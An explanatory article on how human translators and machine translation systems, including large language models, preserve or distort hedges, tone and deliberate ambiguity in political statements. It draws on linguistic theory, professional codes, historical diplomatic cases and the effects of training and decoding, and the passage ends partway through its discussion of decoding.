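# How Language Models Translate Hedges, Tone and Ambiguity in Political Speech

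## What a political sentence conveys besides its facts

Journalists, officials and ordinary readers use machine translation, software that turns text or speech in one language into another, to follow what foreign governments say. Besides facts, a political statement conveys how firmly the speaker is committed to them, how the speaker treats the listener and what the speaker would rather leave open. A translation can keep all the facts and still change the rest. *Meaning drift* is such a change in the strength, tone, attitude or possible readings of a text.

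A French minister might say of a joint military mission, "Nous pourrions être amenés à réexaminer notre participation." The example is invented, but the construction is ordinary in French official prose. It literally means "we could be brought to re-examine our participation". "Pourrions" is a conditional form of the verb for "can". "Être amenés à" is a passive with no agent, which implies that circumstances, not the minister, would bring about the re-examination. "Réexaminer" commits the minister only to a review. English has several ways to put this, including four that range from mild to firm.

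| English version | Change from the French | What a foreign ministry could infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We might be led to reconsider our participation." | Very little, though it is stiff English | France is unhappy but has decided nothing, and would blame events for any review |
| "We may have to reconsider our participation." | Pressure has become necessity | Something specific is pushing France towards a review, and it is worth asking what |
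| "We could reconsider our participation." | The outside pressure has gone | France holds a review in reserve, perhaps as a bargaining threat |
| "We will reconsider our participation." | The possibility has gone too | A review is coming, and allies should plan for a French absence |

None of these versions gets a name, date or country wrong. The order of the middle two is debatable, because "may have to" is more urgent, while "could" leaves the decision to the French. But the "will" version announces a review that the minister only mentioned as a possibility.

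This ranking assumes a reader who takes the words at face value, and foreign ministries often don't. Nicolson (1939), in *Diplomacy*, described the code that British diplomats of the time shared. A government that said it "would feel bound carefully to reconsider their position" was hinting that friendship was about to turn into hostility. The French sentence is worryingly close to that phrase. A ministry that reads by such a code might find even the mildest English version quite alarming, while a newspaper reader sees nothing in it. Nicolson noted that the public tends to conclude from mild language that a crisis cannot be grave, and that careless use of a stock phrase can make a situation look graver than it is. The code is more than eighty years old, and a French minister today may not use it. Still, a translator can remove a warning by rewording a stock phrase, or add one by using a stock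 phrase accidentally.

### Terms for what can drift

A *hedge* is a word or construction that weakens or qualifies a claim, as "to some extent" does in "The talks have to some extent failed." *Modality* is the marking of possibility, necessity, obligation or permission. For example, "The troops may leave in May" expresses a possibility, while "The troops must leave in May" expresses an obligation. Some words, such as "might", both hedge and mark modality, but "must" in an order is not a hedge. Languages also express modality differently. French "Les troupes doivent partir en mai" can mean that the troops are under orders to leave or only that they are scheduled to, and an English translator has to choose between the two meanings.

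An *evidential marker*, such as "reportedly" in "The army has reportedly crossed the river", shows where the speaker's information comes from. French newspapers often use the conditional alone for this, as in "L'armée aurait franchi le fleuve". If the translator writes "The army has crossed the river", the newspaper appears to assert something it had only passed on.

*Commitment strength* is how firmly a speaker stands behind a claim, promise, threat or demand. "We will defend the island" commits a government to more than "We would view an attack with concern." *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022) applies a scale for claims to American political books. The scale comes from FactBank, a collection of English news articles that experts labelled by hand. Each label records how sure a source (whoever holds the belief) is that an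 event does or does not happen: certain, probable or possible. A separate value marks a source who stays uncommitted. A politician who says "Our allies fear an attack" is certain about the fear and uncommitted about the attack. On this scale, the French minister's review is possible, and the "will" version makes it certain.

The scale does not measure obligation, so it cannot distinguish a demand from a forecast. Untrained readers also apply it differently from experts. Gupta and colleagues tried collecting new labels from crowdworkers but dropped the attempt after the results differed greatly from FactBank's.

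*Politeness* is the care a speaker takes over the listener's feelings and standing. "We would be grateful for a reply by Friday" is more polite than "Reply by Friday", but may be just as firm. Nicolson's example is an exquisitely polite request for an answer by six o'clock on a given evening, which any government would rightly treat as an ultimatum. *Register* is the level of formality and social style of language. "The minister declined to comment" is in a more formal register than "The minister wouldn't talk." *Stance* is the attitude a text expresses towards a stated target, whether for, against or neutral, as when a speaker calls a cabinet "the regime" instead of "the government".

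### What linguists mean by a hedge

The linguist George Lakoff, who gave hedges their name, began *Hedges* (1973) with words such as "tall" and "middle-aged". There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, so "He is tall" is often neither plainly true nor plainly false. Lakoff therefore used the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. By Lakoff's rough estimate, an American man of 5'7" was tall to degree 0.3, one of 5'11" to degree 0.8, and one over 6'3" was fully tall. Hedges are "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and each can be described by how it changes these degrees. "Very" lowers them, so a man of 5'9" is tall to degree 0.55 but very tall only to degree 0.2.

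"Sort of" raises the values in the low and middle range but reduces them to zero at the top, because a really tall man is not "sort of tall". A minister who speaks of "a sort of agreement" is therefore denying that there is a full one. If the translation has just "an agreement", the minister now asserts what the original denied.

"Richard Nixon is technically a Quaker" seemed true to Lakoff, but "Strictly speaking, Richard Nixon is a Quaker" seemed false. "Technically" requires only that the formal criterion be met and suggests that something important is missing, whereas "strictly speaking" requires the formal criterion and the other important ones. So a general who says that a truce "technically" holds is hinting at trouble, and a translator who treats the two expressions as synonyms loses the hint.

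The linguist Bruce Fraser later looked at the act a speaker performs as well as the content of the claim. Under his 2010 definition, quoted in *Hedging in Political Discourse* (Rabab'ah and Abu Rumman, 2015), a hedge signals less than full commitment either to a term ("The summit was roughly a success") or to the force of the utterance. *Some Perspectives on Hedging* (Petcova, 2017) gives Fraser's example of weakened force, "I should apologize for running over your cat", in which the speaker has not quite apologised. "Can", "must" and "should" all have this effect before verbs like "apologise", "promise" and "request". A dispute between two governments can be entirely about whether one of them has apologised, and in such a dispute the difference between "we should apologise" and "we apologise" is one of substance.

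Petcova also describes a similar distinction that Ellen Prince and two colleagues made when they studied how doctors talk to each other. The hedge in "His feet were sort of blue" is about the colour, while the hedge in "I think his feet were blue" is about the speaker's confidence. Prince and her colleagues called phrases like "I think" shields. Some shields attribute the claim to somebody else ("according to her estimates"), and these are the same as evidential markers.

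The closest study for political language is Schäffner's *Hedges in political texts* (1998), which looks at hedges from the translator's side. The chapter adopts a four-way classification from the linguist Manfred Pinkal. Bánhegyi (2025), in *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation of Argumentative Political Newspaper Articles*, counts five types in it, apparently by including hedges like "I think" in addition to Pinkal's four. The right-hand column below gives an invented political example of each type.

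| Type of hedge | Typical words | In a political sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidentiality | I think, it seems | "It seems the talks have stalled." |
| Modifying | fairly, too, typical | "The coalition is fairly stable." |
| Quantifying | in some respect, in every respect | "In some respects the treaty has worked." |
| Despecifying | kind of, roughly | "We propose a kind of federation." |
| Specifying | real, genuine, true, exactly | "Europe needs a genuine union." |

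Schäffner concentrated on specifying hedges, the least obvious type. "Genuine" narrows the idea of a union, and it can also insinuate that the present union is a sham. Whether a foreign reader catches the insinuation depends on whether the nearest word in the other language carries it too. Schäffner compared originals with translations and found that a hedge can stay the same type, change type, or disappear, and that translations can contain hedges with no counterpart in the original. These were human translations from the 1990s or earlier, so such changes predate translation by language models.

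### Vague words, double readings and deliberate ambiguity

People tend to call all of these "ambiguous", but they need different treatment. A vague word has one meaning with no sharp boundary. If a government promises "substantial" troop cuts, there is no exact number at which cuts become substantial. The translator needs a word that is about as vague, and "cuts of a third" would be a mistake even if everyone privately expects a third.

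A sentence with two readings has two separate meanings with none in between, and each may be precise. "We will not withdraw because of the vote" can mean that the vote is the reason for staying, or that the country may withdraw, but for some other reason. Usually the speaker meant one of them and the context shows which, so a translator who picks that one helps the reader.

Deliberate ambiguity is wording chosen so that parties can read it in more than one way. Suppose two governments "reaffirm their existing commitments on the strait" without ever having agreed on what those commitments are. Each can defend its own reading at home, and they may have agreed to the declaration only because of this. *How to Ask a Diplomat a Question*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes such vagueness as protection for both the government and the person speaking. Biljana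 Scott, who teaches diplomatic language, considers the skill of detecting and using "the unsaid" (what language conveys implicitly) central to diplomacy.

Readers can't tell from a sentence alone whether its ambiguity is deliberate. A vague word or a phrase with two readings could come from a careful drafter or a tired one. In the French example, "réexaminer" does not settle whether France would leave, send fewer soldiers or ask for new terms. The minister may not have decided, or may have decided and want the allies to worry. The English "reconsider" keeps all these possibilities open. "Reconsider whether to stay" reads like a harmless clarification, but it narrows the meaning, and disputes over treaty texts have centered on smaller changes.

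### Doubt, courtesy and blame

The same hedge can do different jobs. In "Le vote aura peut-être lieu jeudi", the French word "peut-être" ("perhaps") expresses doubt, and "The vote may take place on Thursday" is a fine translation. In "Vous pourriez peut-être nous transmettre le texte", the speaker has no doubt about wanting the text and uses the word to be polite, so "Could you kindly send us the text?" is closer in meaning than a sentence about likelihood. In "Nous avons peut-être sous-estimé le risque", a minister may know very well that the government underestimated the risk, and hedges to avoid saying so on the record. "We may have underestimated the risk" still avoids the admission, while "We probably underestimated the risk" goes some way towards making it.

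Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose work Petcova summarises, explain courteous hedging through the idea of face, a person's public self-image. Requests and criticisms threaten the listener's face, and a hedge lets the listener keep it. Hedging to avoid blame protects the speaker instead.

It is hard to establish how often politicians hedge for each reason. Rabab’ah and Abu Rumman cite several studies that disagree. Fraser examined George W. Bush's 2007 press conferences and found hedges that showed a lack of precision, but no sign of hedging for evasion or politeness. Many words that looked like hedges weren't working as hedges. A study of speeches by Tony Blair and the Slovak politician Mikuláš Dzurinda found that they hedged out of diplomacy, politeness and respect. Another study, of seventeen interviews with Arab politicians during the Iraq war, attributed most hedging to avoidance.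 Differences between the speakers and occasions may account for much of the disagreement. But the analysts are also inferring motives from transcripts, and a translator has to make the same guess in less time.

Counting hedge words is of limited use in judging a translation, which could keep the same number of hedges as the original and get half of them wrong. *Quod licet Iovi* (2024), which covers 22 press-conference speeches by US politicians, found that approximators (words like "about") were the most common hedges, followed by modal verbs. Rabab’ah and Abu Rumman found that modal verbs, above all "can", were the most common in 25 speeches by King Abdullah II of Jordan. Given Fraser's warning, some of those uses of "can" may well be plain statements of ability rather than hedges.

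Even a hedge that plainly expresses doubt may convey a different amount of doubt in another language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers that an AI model had phrased with varying confidence, and to mark the lowest and highest probability each phrasing suggested. In every language, the average range covered more than a fifth of the scale. Japanese readers gave the confident phrasings lower values than readers of other languages did, and Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident ones higher values. The average ranges were similar in English (0.387 to 0.613) and French (0.372 to 0.625). This is mildly reassuring for the minister's "pourrions", although the study tested answers to factual quiz questions, not threats.

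Getting hedges wrong can also make listeners think less of a speaker, and the effect may be worse for fluent speakers. Fraser observed that second-language learners who fail to hedge properly can seem rude, and that listeners expect more of advanced learners, whose grammar suggests that they know better. A politician whose speech is machine-translated into fluent prose is probably in much the same position, since readers see no clumsy wording that would make them suspect something is missing.

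### Two kinds of translation software

A *dedicated translation system* is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that its developers trained only or mainly to translate. The examples are very large numbers of paired texts, such as French sentences and their English translations. Users can usually choose the languages but adjust little else.

*LLM translation* is translation by a large language model, the kind of general system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model has learned from vast amounts of text, most of it not paired with translations, and it translates when a user asks it to in a written instruction called a prompt. The user can also explain in the prompt that the text is a diplomatic note and ask the model to keep every qualification, then afterwards ask why it wrote "may". The model's training and the way it selects each word both affect how it translates a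 hedge.

Readers do not always know which kind they are reading, and they may not have asked for either. The social network X is the clearest current example. According to Social Media Today, X began phasing out Google Translate in June 2025 and making its own AI system the main source of translations. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that on April 7, 2026, X started extending automatic translation by Grok, the large language model on its platform, from the United States to users worldwide. Foreign posts now arrive already translated, and anyone who prefers the originals has to switch the feature off in the settings.

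In other settings, the reader has more control over the translation, or another person handles it first. Someone who pastes a speech into a chatbot has chosen to translate it and has the original. Meeting software such as Microsoft Teams can show live translated subtitles, which disappear before anyone can check them. A journalist may quote from a machine translation of a foreign statement, and the newspaper's readers then never see the source. Government offices use translation software too, and the European Commission runs its own service, eTranslation, for public administrations. An official there who is unsure about a "may" can often ask a colleague who reads French. By contrast, someone scrolling through X on a phone could see only the English, "We will reconsider our participation", under the minister's own name.

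## What diplomatic translation requires

Official translators and interpreters have long had to handle hedges, tone and ambiguity, and their professional bodies and employers have written down much of what they expect. These rules conflict in places and were not written for language models, but they are the closest thing to an agreed standard for what a translation of a political statement should preserve.

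### Fidelity in the professional codes

AUSIT's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) has the plainest rule about the strength of a statement. Members of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators must not "soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". Interpreters, who work with speech while translators work with text, must also preserve the speaker's emotions and pass on obvious untruths unchanged. In court, they also keep hesitations and incoherence. If a minister said "We might, well, perhaps look at this again", an interpreter would keep the "well" in court and could probably drop it at a trade summit, but could not change the sentence to "We will look at this again" in either place.

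A faithful translation may need to depart from the literal wording. Under the *Code of Ethics & Guidelines for Professional Conduct*, a Canadian code for sign-language interpreters, fidelity includes tone and deeper meaning, and members should not confuse it with literalness. Writers of French official letters, for example, often close by begging the recipient to accept the expression of their distinguished sentiments. Keeping those words in English would make a routine letter sound servile or sarcastic, so "Yours sincerely" is the more faithful translation.

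The interpreters at summits often belong to the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC). The 2018 version of its *Code of professional ethics* (2014) has no clause on fidelity. It covers secrecy, competence and working conditions. Members ask for speeches in advance, insist on a direct view of the speaker and do not normally work alone in a booth. AIIC probably still cares about fidelity. The profession has long pictured the interpreter as a conduit for somebody else's message, so members may have seen no need to write that down. Several of the working conditions also help preserve tone, since an interpreter who can't see the speaker's face may not realize that a threat was meant as a joke.

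The United Nations requires its translators to convey both the meaning and the tone of the original and to be aware of political nuances, according to *Translation*, an outline of its translation services. Its interpreters adopt the "delivery, tone and convictions of the speaker", according to UN Geneva's *Translation and Editing*, so the same interpreter may have to sound convinced by opposing governments on the same day.

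### Verbs that oblige, permit and forbid

A single verb in a legal text can determine whether something is a duty or a possibility. The European Commission's *English Style Guide* (2023) therefore specifies which verb to use for each function in the articles of EU legislation. The examples and near misses below are invented.

| Function | Verb | Example | Near miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | shall | "Each party shall admit inspectors." | "Should admit" turns the duty into advice |
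| Prohibition | shall not | "Inspectors shall not copy files." | "May not copy" could be a guess that they won't |
| Permission | may | "Inspectors may copy files." | "Shall copy" obliges them to do it |
| Permission not to act | need not | "Inspectors need not give notice." | "Shall not give notice" forbids a warning |

The Commission warns against "may not" in prohibitions because readers could take it to express possibility, though it admits that EU texts contain many examples. Outside the articles, for instance in the recitals that give a law's reasons, translators write "must" instead of "shall" to express an obligation of the same strength.

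The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), which the EU institutions wrote for people who draft its laws, says that French uses the present tense where English uses "shall". In a binding article, "Chaque partie admet les inspecteurs" therefore means "Each party shall admit the inspectors". A translator who didn't know the convention could write "Each party admits the inspectors", which describes what is happening and loses the obligation. The guide also bars imperative forms from non-binding acts, where drafters use phrases like "It is recommended that", so a translator who puts "shall" into a political declaration makes it look like law.

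UN resolutions similarly begin each paragraph with a conventional verb or phrase. *Translation at the United Nations as Specialised Translation* (Cao and Zhao, 2008) lists dozens of them, including "suggests", "urges", "regrets", "deplores" and "condemns". Translators should use the equivalent established in earlier resolutions. In French, "requests" is "prie", which elsewhere can mean "begs" or "prays", so a translator who relied on a general dictionary could get the tone badly wrong.

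Small changes in meaning get through even at the UN, which employs people to check its language versions against each other. Cao and Zhao print a 2004 General Assembly resolution in three languages and consider its wording fairly easy to translate. In the English version, the Assembly invites comments on "any future action regarding the articles", and in the French, on "la décision à prendre" (the decision to be taken). The English leaves open whether anything will happen, while the French suggests that a decision is coming. The difference is probably harmless.

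### Why negotiators leave wording open

Negotiators often run out of time or concessions before they have settled every disagreement. Cao and Zhao describe how they then gloss over what remains with vague or ambiguous words, giving up clarity to get consensus. Such wording lets each government defend its own reading at home. It also postpones the dispute until the governments or the circumstances have changed, which is sometimes all anyone hoped for.

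A government that accepts a vague clause hoping for a generous reading could end up with less than a plain compromise would have given it. The *Joint Practical Guide* warns drafters that the EU's Court of Justice may interpret an unclear provision restrictively.

When two sides leave a clause vague because they could not agree on one meaning, a translator who picks a meaning settles the disagreement in one side's favor. Cao and Zhao conclude that translators should not clarify vague wording in such texts, because they could upset the balance between the parties and misrepresent what they intended. Adding vagueness is also a mistake, because it gives a party a way out that it did not negotiate.

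Deliberate vagueness is especially hard to tell from a slip at the UN, where, as Cao and Zhao point out, many drafters write in a language that isn't their own. When the intent is unclear, it makes sense for the translator to ask. AUSIT expects translators to tell the client about ambiguities and imprecise terms in the source, except in certified translations that must reproduce the source exactly. The *Joint Practical Guide* encourages drafters to listen to translators' comments, and in many cases recommends changing the original rather than repairing the problem in the translation. But the European Parliament's *Quality Handbook for the External Contractors of DG Translation* (2024) requires contractors to deliver a text free of notes and highlighting, so they need someone they can write to separately with their questions.

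Sometimes the target language has no word as ambiguous as the original. French uses "responsabilité" for both "responsibility" and "liability", so a translator into French loses the distinction, and a translator into English has to choose between the two words. If a government accepts its "responsabilité" for an oil spill, translating the word as "liability" suggests that the government will pay, while "responsibility" may not.

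### When every language version is the original

The original text usually settles disputes over a translation, but treaties often have several originals. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, covers treaties authenticated in more than one language. *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law*, from the Law Council of Australia, summarises the main rules. Each authentic text has equal authority, and readers presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the texts differ, readers have to reconcile them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

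The parties to a treaty can agree that one text will prevail if the texts differ. Otherwise, an interpreter who finds a difference first considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the purpose of the treaty, and then supplementary material such as the negotiating record. The interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts only if these methods don't resolve the difference.

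Lawyers doubt that Article 33 settles much. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that it provides "a mere veneer of certainty" because it presumes that the texts share one meaning, which they may not. *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* proposes a three-step method to fill what it calls a "vacuum of practical guidance" on when to compare the texts. According to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*, which gives six language versions equal authority, courts often prefer the clearer text or the one in the language they know best.

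The preference for clear texts puts deliberate ambiguity at risk. If five translators keep a vague phrase vague and a sixth makes it more precise, a court might follow the sixth version because it is the clearest, and so interpret the treaty according to its least faithful translation.

### "From territories" and "des territoires"

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Security Council Resolution 242. In June 1967, Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On November 22 the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, which was based on a British draft. Among its principles for peace is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit".

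The English can mean withdrawal from all the territories or from only some of them. In French, the "des" after "retrait" ("withdrawal") is a contraction of "de" and "les", so the natural reading is "from *the* territories", meaning all those that Israel had just occupied. The translator could have written "de territoires occupés", but that leans towards "some". French has no plural without an article that is quite as ambiguous as the English one. Russian has no articles, so a Russian translation could easily leave the point open.

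Israel argued that the missing "the" was deliberate. British and American diplomats had refused requests to add "the" or "all" during the negotiations. The negotiators had worked from an English draft, and the French text was a translation of it. The resolution also affirms every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries", which Israel read as allowing the parties to draw new ones. Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, told the Council in effect that the resolution did not contain what its drafters had consciously left out.

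Arab governments pointed to the preamble, which stresses "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war" and makes no exception for part of the territory. They could also rely on the French text. France's ambassador told the Council after the vote that it was equally authentic and unambiguous. India and the Soviet Union also stated for the record that they understood the resolution to require full withdrawal. The lawyer John McHugo later argued that, in English, a sign telling owners to keep dogs on the lead near ponds covers every pond, even without "the" or "all".

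Article 33 does not settle the question. A Council resolution is not a treaty, though the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that the Convention's rules on interpretation can offer guidance. Applied by analogy, the reconciling rule favours full withdrawal, because that reading fits both texts and partial withdrawal fits only the English comfortably. But the rule also takes account of object and purpose, so the mention of secure boundaries matters again, and the negotiating record supports Israel's position on the missing definite article.

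The English text allows a partial withdrawal but does not endorse one or specify its extent. In 1969 the American secretary of state, William Rogers, said that any changes to the old lines should be "insubstantial", which meant much smaller changes than many Israelis had in mind. The ambiguity mattered because a resolution that said "all" or "some" would probably not have passed unanimously. But one side could use a small word in the French version to make an argument that it could not make from the English.

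### "Mokusatsu"

On July 26, 1945, the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's unconditional surrender. Two days later the Japanese prime minister, Suzuki Kantarō, told reporters that the government would "mokusatsu" it. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "killing". Japan's Dōmei news agency translated it into English as "ignores". The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki followed on August 6 and 9.

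In 1950 Kazuo Kawai, who had covered the discussions in Japan's foreign ministry and later lectured on Far Eastern history at Stanford, argued that this was a tragic misunderstanding. In Kawai's account, Suzuki meant to withhold comment, but the Allies thought he was rejecting the terms. *Harper's* spread the idea in a 1953 article, "The Great Mokusatsu Mistake". In 1968 the technical journal of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, published an essay that used the case to warn translators to make ambiguity clear to the reader instead of silently choosing a meaning.

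The lesson is sound, but the example is poor. Most modern historians think the Allies understood Suzuki correctly. Prewar Japanese-English dictionaries defined *mokusatsu* as "take no notice of" and "treat with silent contempt". The 1954 edition of one dictionary, published after the controversy had begun, added "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", and the 1974 edition dropped it. Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on Japan, wrote in 1980 that "no comment" is not what Suzuki said and that the word doesn't imply it even obliquely.

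The rest of Suzuki's statement is better evidence of what he meant than any dictionary. He called the declaration a rehash of earlier demands, saw no great value in it and promised to fight on to the end. Even if the translation in the middle reads "withhold comment", the statement is still a refusal. The declaration had also demanded a prompt answer and would accept only one answer, so a true "no comment" would have failed as well.

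Suzuki may still have meant something milder than his words suggest. The historian John Toland thought Suzuki chose the word more to placate the army, which opposed surrender, than to signal anything to the Allies. A translator could not have solved that problem, because even a perfect translation of words chosen for an audience at home can mislead an audience abroad.

### "We will bury you"

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors at a reception in Moscow in November 1956, "Мы вас похороним". His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this as "We will bury you". Michael Leventhal, who founded an AI laboratory in Mali, opens an essay on AI translation with this case and calls the translation exact. The Russian verb means to bury, as one buries a body.

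The sentence before it suggests a milder meaning. Khrushchev had just said that history was on the Soviet side, whether his listeners liked it or not, so "you" was probably the capitalist system and the burial a forecast. Communists in the audience would have known the *Communist Manifesto*, in which the bourgeoisie produces its own gravediggers. In 1963 Khrushchev said that he hadn't meant burying anyone with a shovel and that the West's own working class would do the burying. A politician's later explanation of an embarrassing remark is not the best evidence, but the context of 1956 supports his.

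Leventhal imagines a diplomatic translation in which "historical trends favor our approach" and time will show "which system proves more resilient". This keeps Khrushchev's forecast but hides his rudeness to a room full of ambassadors, which AUSIT's rule against softening would forbid an interpreter to do. "We will outlive you" might have been a better compromise, since it is blunt and still sounds like a forecast, though it loses the image of burial. In a written translation, the literal "We will bury you" with a short note on the preceding sentence would have served readers better than either.

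The claim that a different translation would have changed events is much harder to believe. Leventhal says the words helped create the conditions for the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the crisis came six years later and had more concrete causes, notably Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### "Very sorry" in two languages

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained its crew of 24. Beijing demanded an apology, and Washington insisted it had done nothing wrong.

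On April 11 the American ambassador gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, "sorry" can express sympathy ("I'm sorry about your father") or admit fault ("I'm sorry I broke it"). Chinese tends to use different words for the two meanings.

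The American embassy's Chinese version used "feichang wanxi", an expression of sorrow over a loss, for the pilot, and "feichang baoqian", a fairly mild apology, for the landing. Chinese official media used "shenbiao qianyi", which is closer to "expresses deep apology". Neither version used "daoqian", the word for the formal apology that China had demanded. American officials told their public that they had expressed regret but had not apologised, Chinese newspapers reported that the Americans had said sorry, and the crew left the next day.

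The divergence here was deliberate. Both governments had experts who could read both languages, and both knew what the other would announce. The translations probably helped each side back down, although both had many other reasons to end the standoff. It also mattered that the letter served only one purpose. Once the crew was home, nobody had to apply the word "sorry" to anything, whereas Resolution 242 was supposed to guide the division of land for decades.

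The arrangement also depended on each public reading mostly its own version. A translator working for neither government could not in good conscience have chosen one of the Chinese phrases without mentioning the other.

### A working rule and its limits

Most of these norms support the rule that a translator should keep the original's strength, tone and range of possible readings as far as the target language allows. Where the language forces a choice, the translator should tell whoever commissioned the work and leave it to the author to correct the original.

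This is harder in live interpreting. AUSIT wants interpreters to ask for repetition or explanation when something is unclear, and to tell everyone present that they are doing so. They can do that with four people at a table, but an interpreter in a booth above a plenary session can't stop a foreign minister mid-sentence. UN Geneva also points out that no one can revise the interpretation before the audience hears it.

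Speed makes these problems worse. UN News' *Juggling a cacophony of tongues, UN interpreters avert linguistic disaster* (2013) reports that interpreters have been drawn into political disputes, including the one between Greece and its northern neighbour over the name "Macedonia". Under a 1995 accord, the provisional name was "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". An interpreter who shortened this to "Macedonia" to keep up would appear to take a side. Hedges are just as easy to drop under such pressure, and researchers have measured how human interpreters handle them.

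Interpreters also soften on purpose. Westmount Magazine's *Walking a fine line* recounts an interpreter's story from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. A Spanish-speaking delegate said bluntly that he would abide by a decision of the Council's president but basically disagreed with him. The British interpreter toned it down. The delegate noticed and raised his voice, the interpreter repeated the polite version, and the president called a recess. The interpreter may have meant to keep the peace, but the delegate wanted his anger to show, and the others in the room didn't know he was angry until he got louder.

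Written translation allows time for revision, but the guidance puts wording first for some texts and effect first for others. The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) require translators of legal acts to keep even the sentence boundaries of the source. For speeches and press releases, they ask for a persuasive translation that reads like an original, with impact as "a key criterion". The European Parliament also allows a freer style for speeches, and it tells translators of parliamentary questions to turn assertions into questions, which removes some of their force.

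The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the Commission mostly translates its own speeches and wants its message to work in every language. According to the same info sheets, letters and documents from member states need a plainer translation that gives officials an accurate account of the content they have to act on. A speech by another government's minister is closer to these incoming documents than to the Commission's own speeches.

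The French minister's "Nous pourrions être amenés à réexaminer notre participation" could therefore have two defensible translations. A press office that wanted the sentence to sound natural to English-speaking voters might choose "We may have to reconsider our participation". An allied foreign ministry trying to work out what France had committed to would be better served by the stiffer "We might be led to reconsider our participation". Developers who write rules for language models face the same choice, often without knowing who will use the translation.

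## How a translation model changes the strength of a sentence

For each source sentence, a translation model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible translations, and the program outputs one of them. The software has no setting for how firm the wording should be. Whether the translation is as tentative as the original depends on what the model learned in training, how the program picks a wording, what the grammar of the target language allows and how much of the surrounding text the model is given.

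### What training rewards

Developers train a dedicated translation system on source sentences, x, paired with their human translations, y. The model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of the words gives the probability of the whole translation, p(y|x). Training adjusts the model to make the human translations as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log p(y|x) over all the pairs.

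This objective does not measure the strength of a sentence. If human translators wrote "could" for "pourrions" in half of the pairs and "will" in a tenth, a well-fitted model gives the two words roughly those probabilities. So it learns translators' habits, including the dropped hedges that Schäffner found in human work. The objective also does not distinguish bad mistakes from mild ones. When the human translation has "could", probability that the model gives to "will" raises the loss as much as probability that it gives to "might".

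A large language model first learns to predict the next word in general text. Developers then usually train it on preferences. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will like. *RIVAL* (2025) applies the usual objective to translation, which is to maximise the average reward while keeping the model within a set distance of a reference version. Direct preference optimization needs no reward model. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) explains that it makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

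A rater who doesn't check every word against the source may well prefer the crisper sentence, and reward models seem to score hedged text lower. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening words. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters also tend to prefer wording to which a model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. That preference would favour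 stock phrases.

None of this is evidence about translation. In a quiz answer the hedge expresses the model's own doubt, and a confident correct answer is better, but in a translation the hedge belongs to the speaker, and a bilingual rater should count its loss as an error. Much depends on the raters. *Tower+* (2025), a language model specialised for translation, was developed using professional linguists' corrections and their choices between competing translations. Linguists are more likely than ordinary chatbot users to notice a missing "may". Tower+ also shows that dedicated translation systems and LLMs are becoming less distinct. According to *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), translation researchers have long explored preference learning too.

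### Picking one wording out of many

Suppose a model assigns the probabilities below to four translations of the French minister's "Nous pourrions être amenés à réexaminer notre participation". The numbers are invented, and a good model would probably assign a much lower probability to the translation with "will".

| Wording | Probability | Average similarity to all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We may have to reconsider our participation." | 0.22 | 0.566 |
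| "We could reconsider our participation." | 0.20 | 0.560 |
| "We might be led to reconsider our participation." | 0.18 | 0.554 |
| "We will reconsider our participation." | 0.40 | 0.520 |

A program that picks the most likely wording outputs "We will reconsider our participation", even though tentative versions have 60% of the probability. That 60% is split among three wordings, each less likely than the firm one. If the firm meaning were instead split between "will", "shall" and "are going to", the program could pick a tentative wording even when the firm meaning was more likely overall.

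No program can score every possible sentence, so developers use shortcuts. Beam search builds translations word by word and keeps only a few of the best beginnings. Greedy decoding keeps just one, and researchers have measured its effect on hedges. In this example the wordings differ from the second word, so with greedy decoding the word chosen after "We" determines how firm France's position sounds. A program can also draw words at random according to their probabilities, in which case about four in ten readers would get the announcement and six in ten would get a hint.

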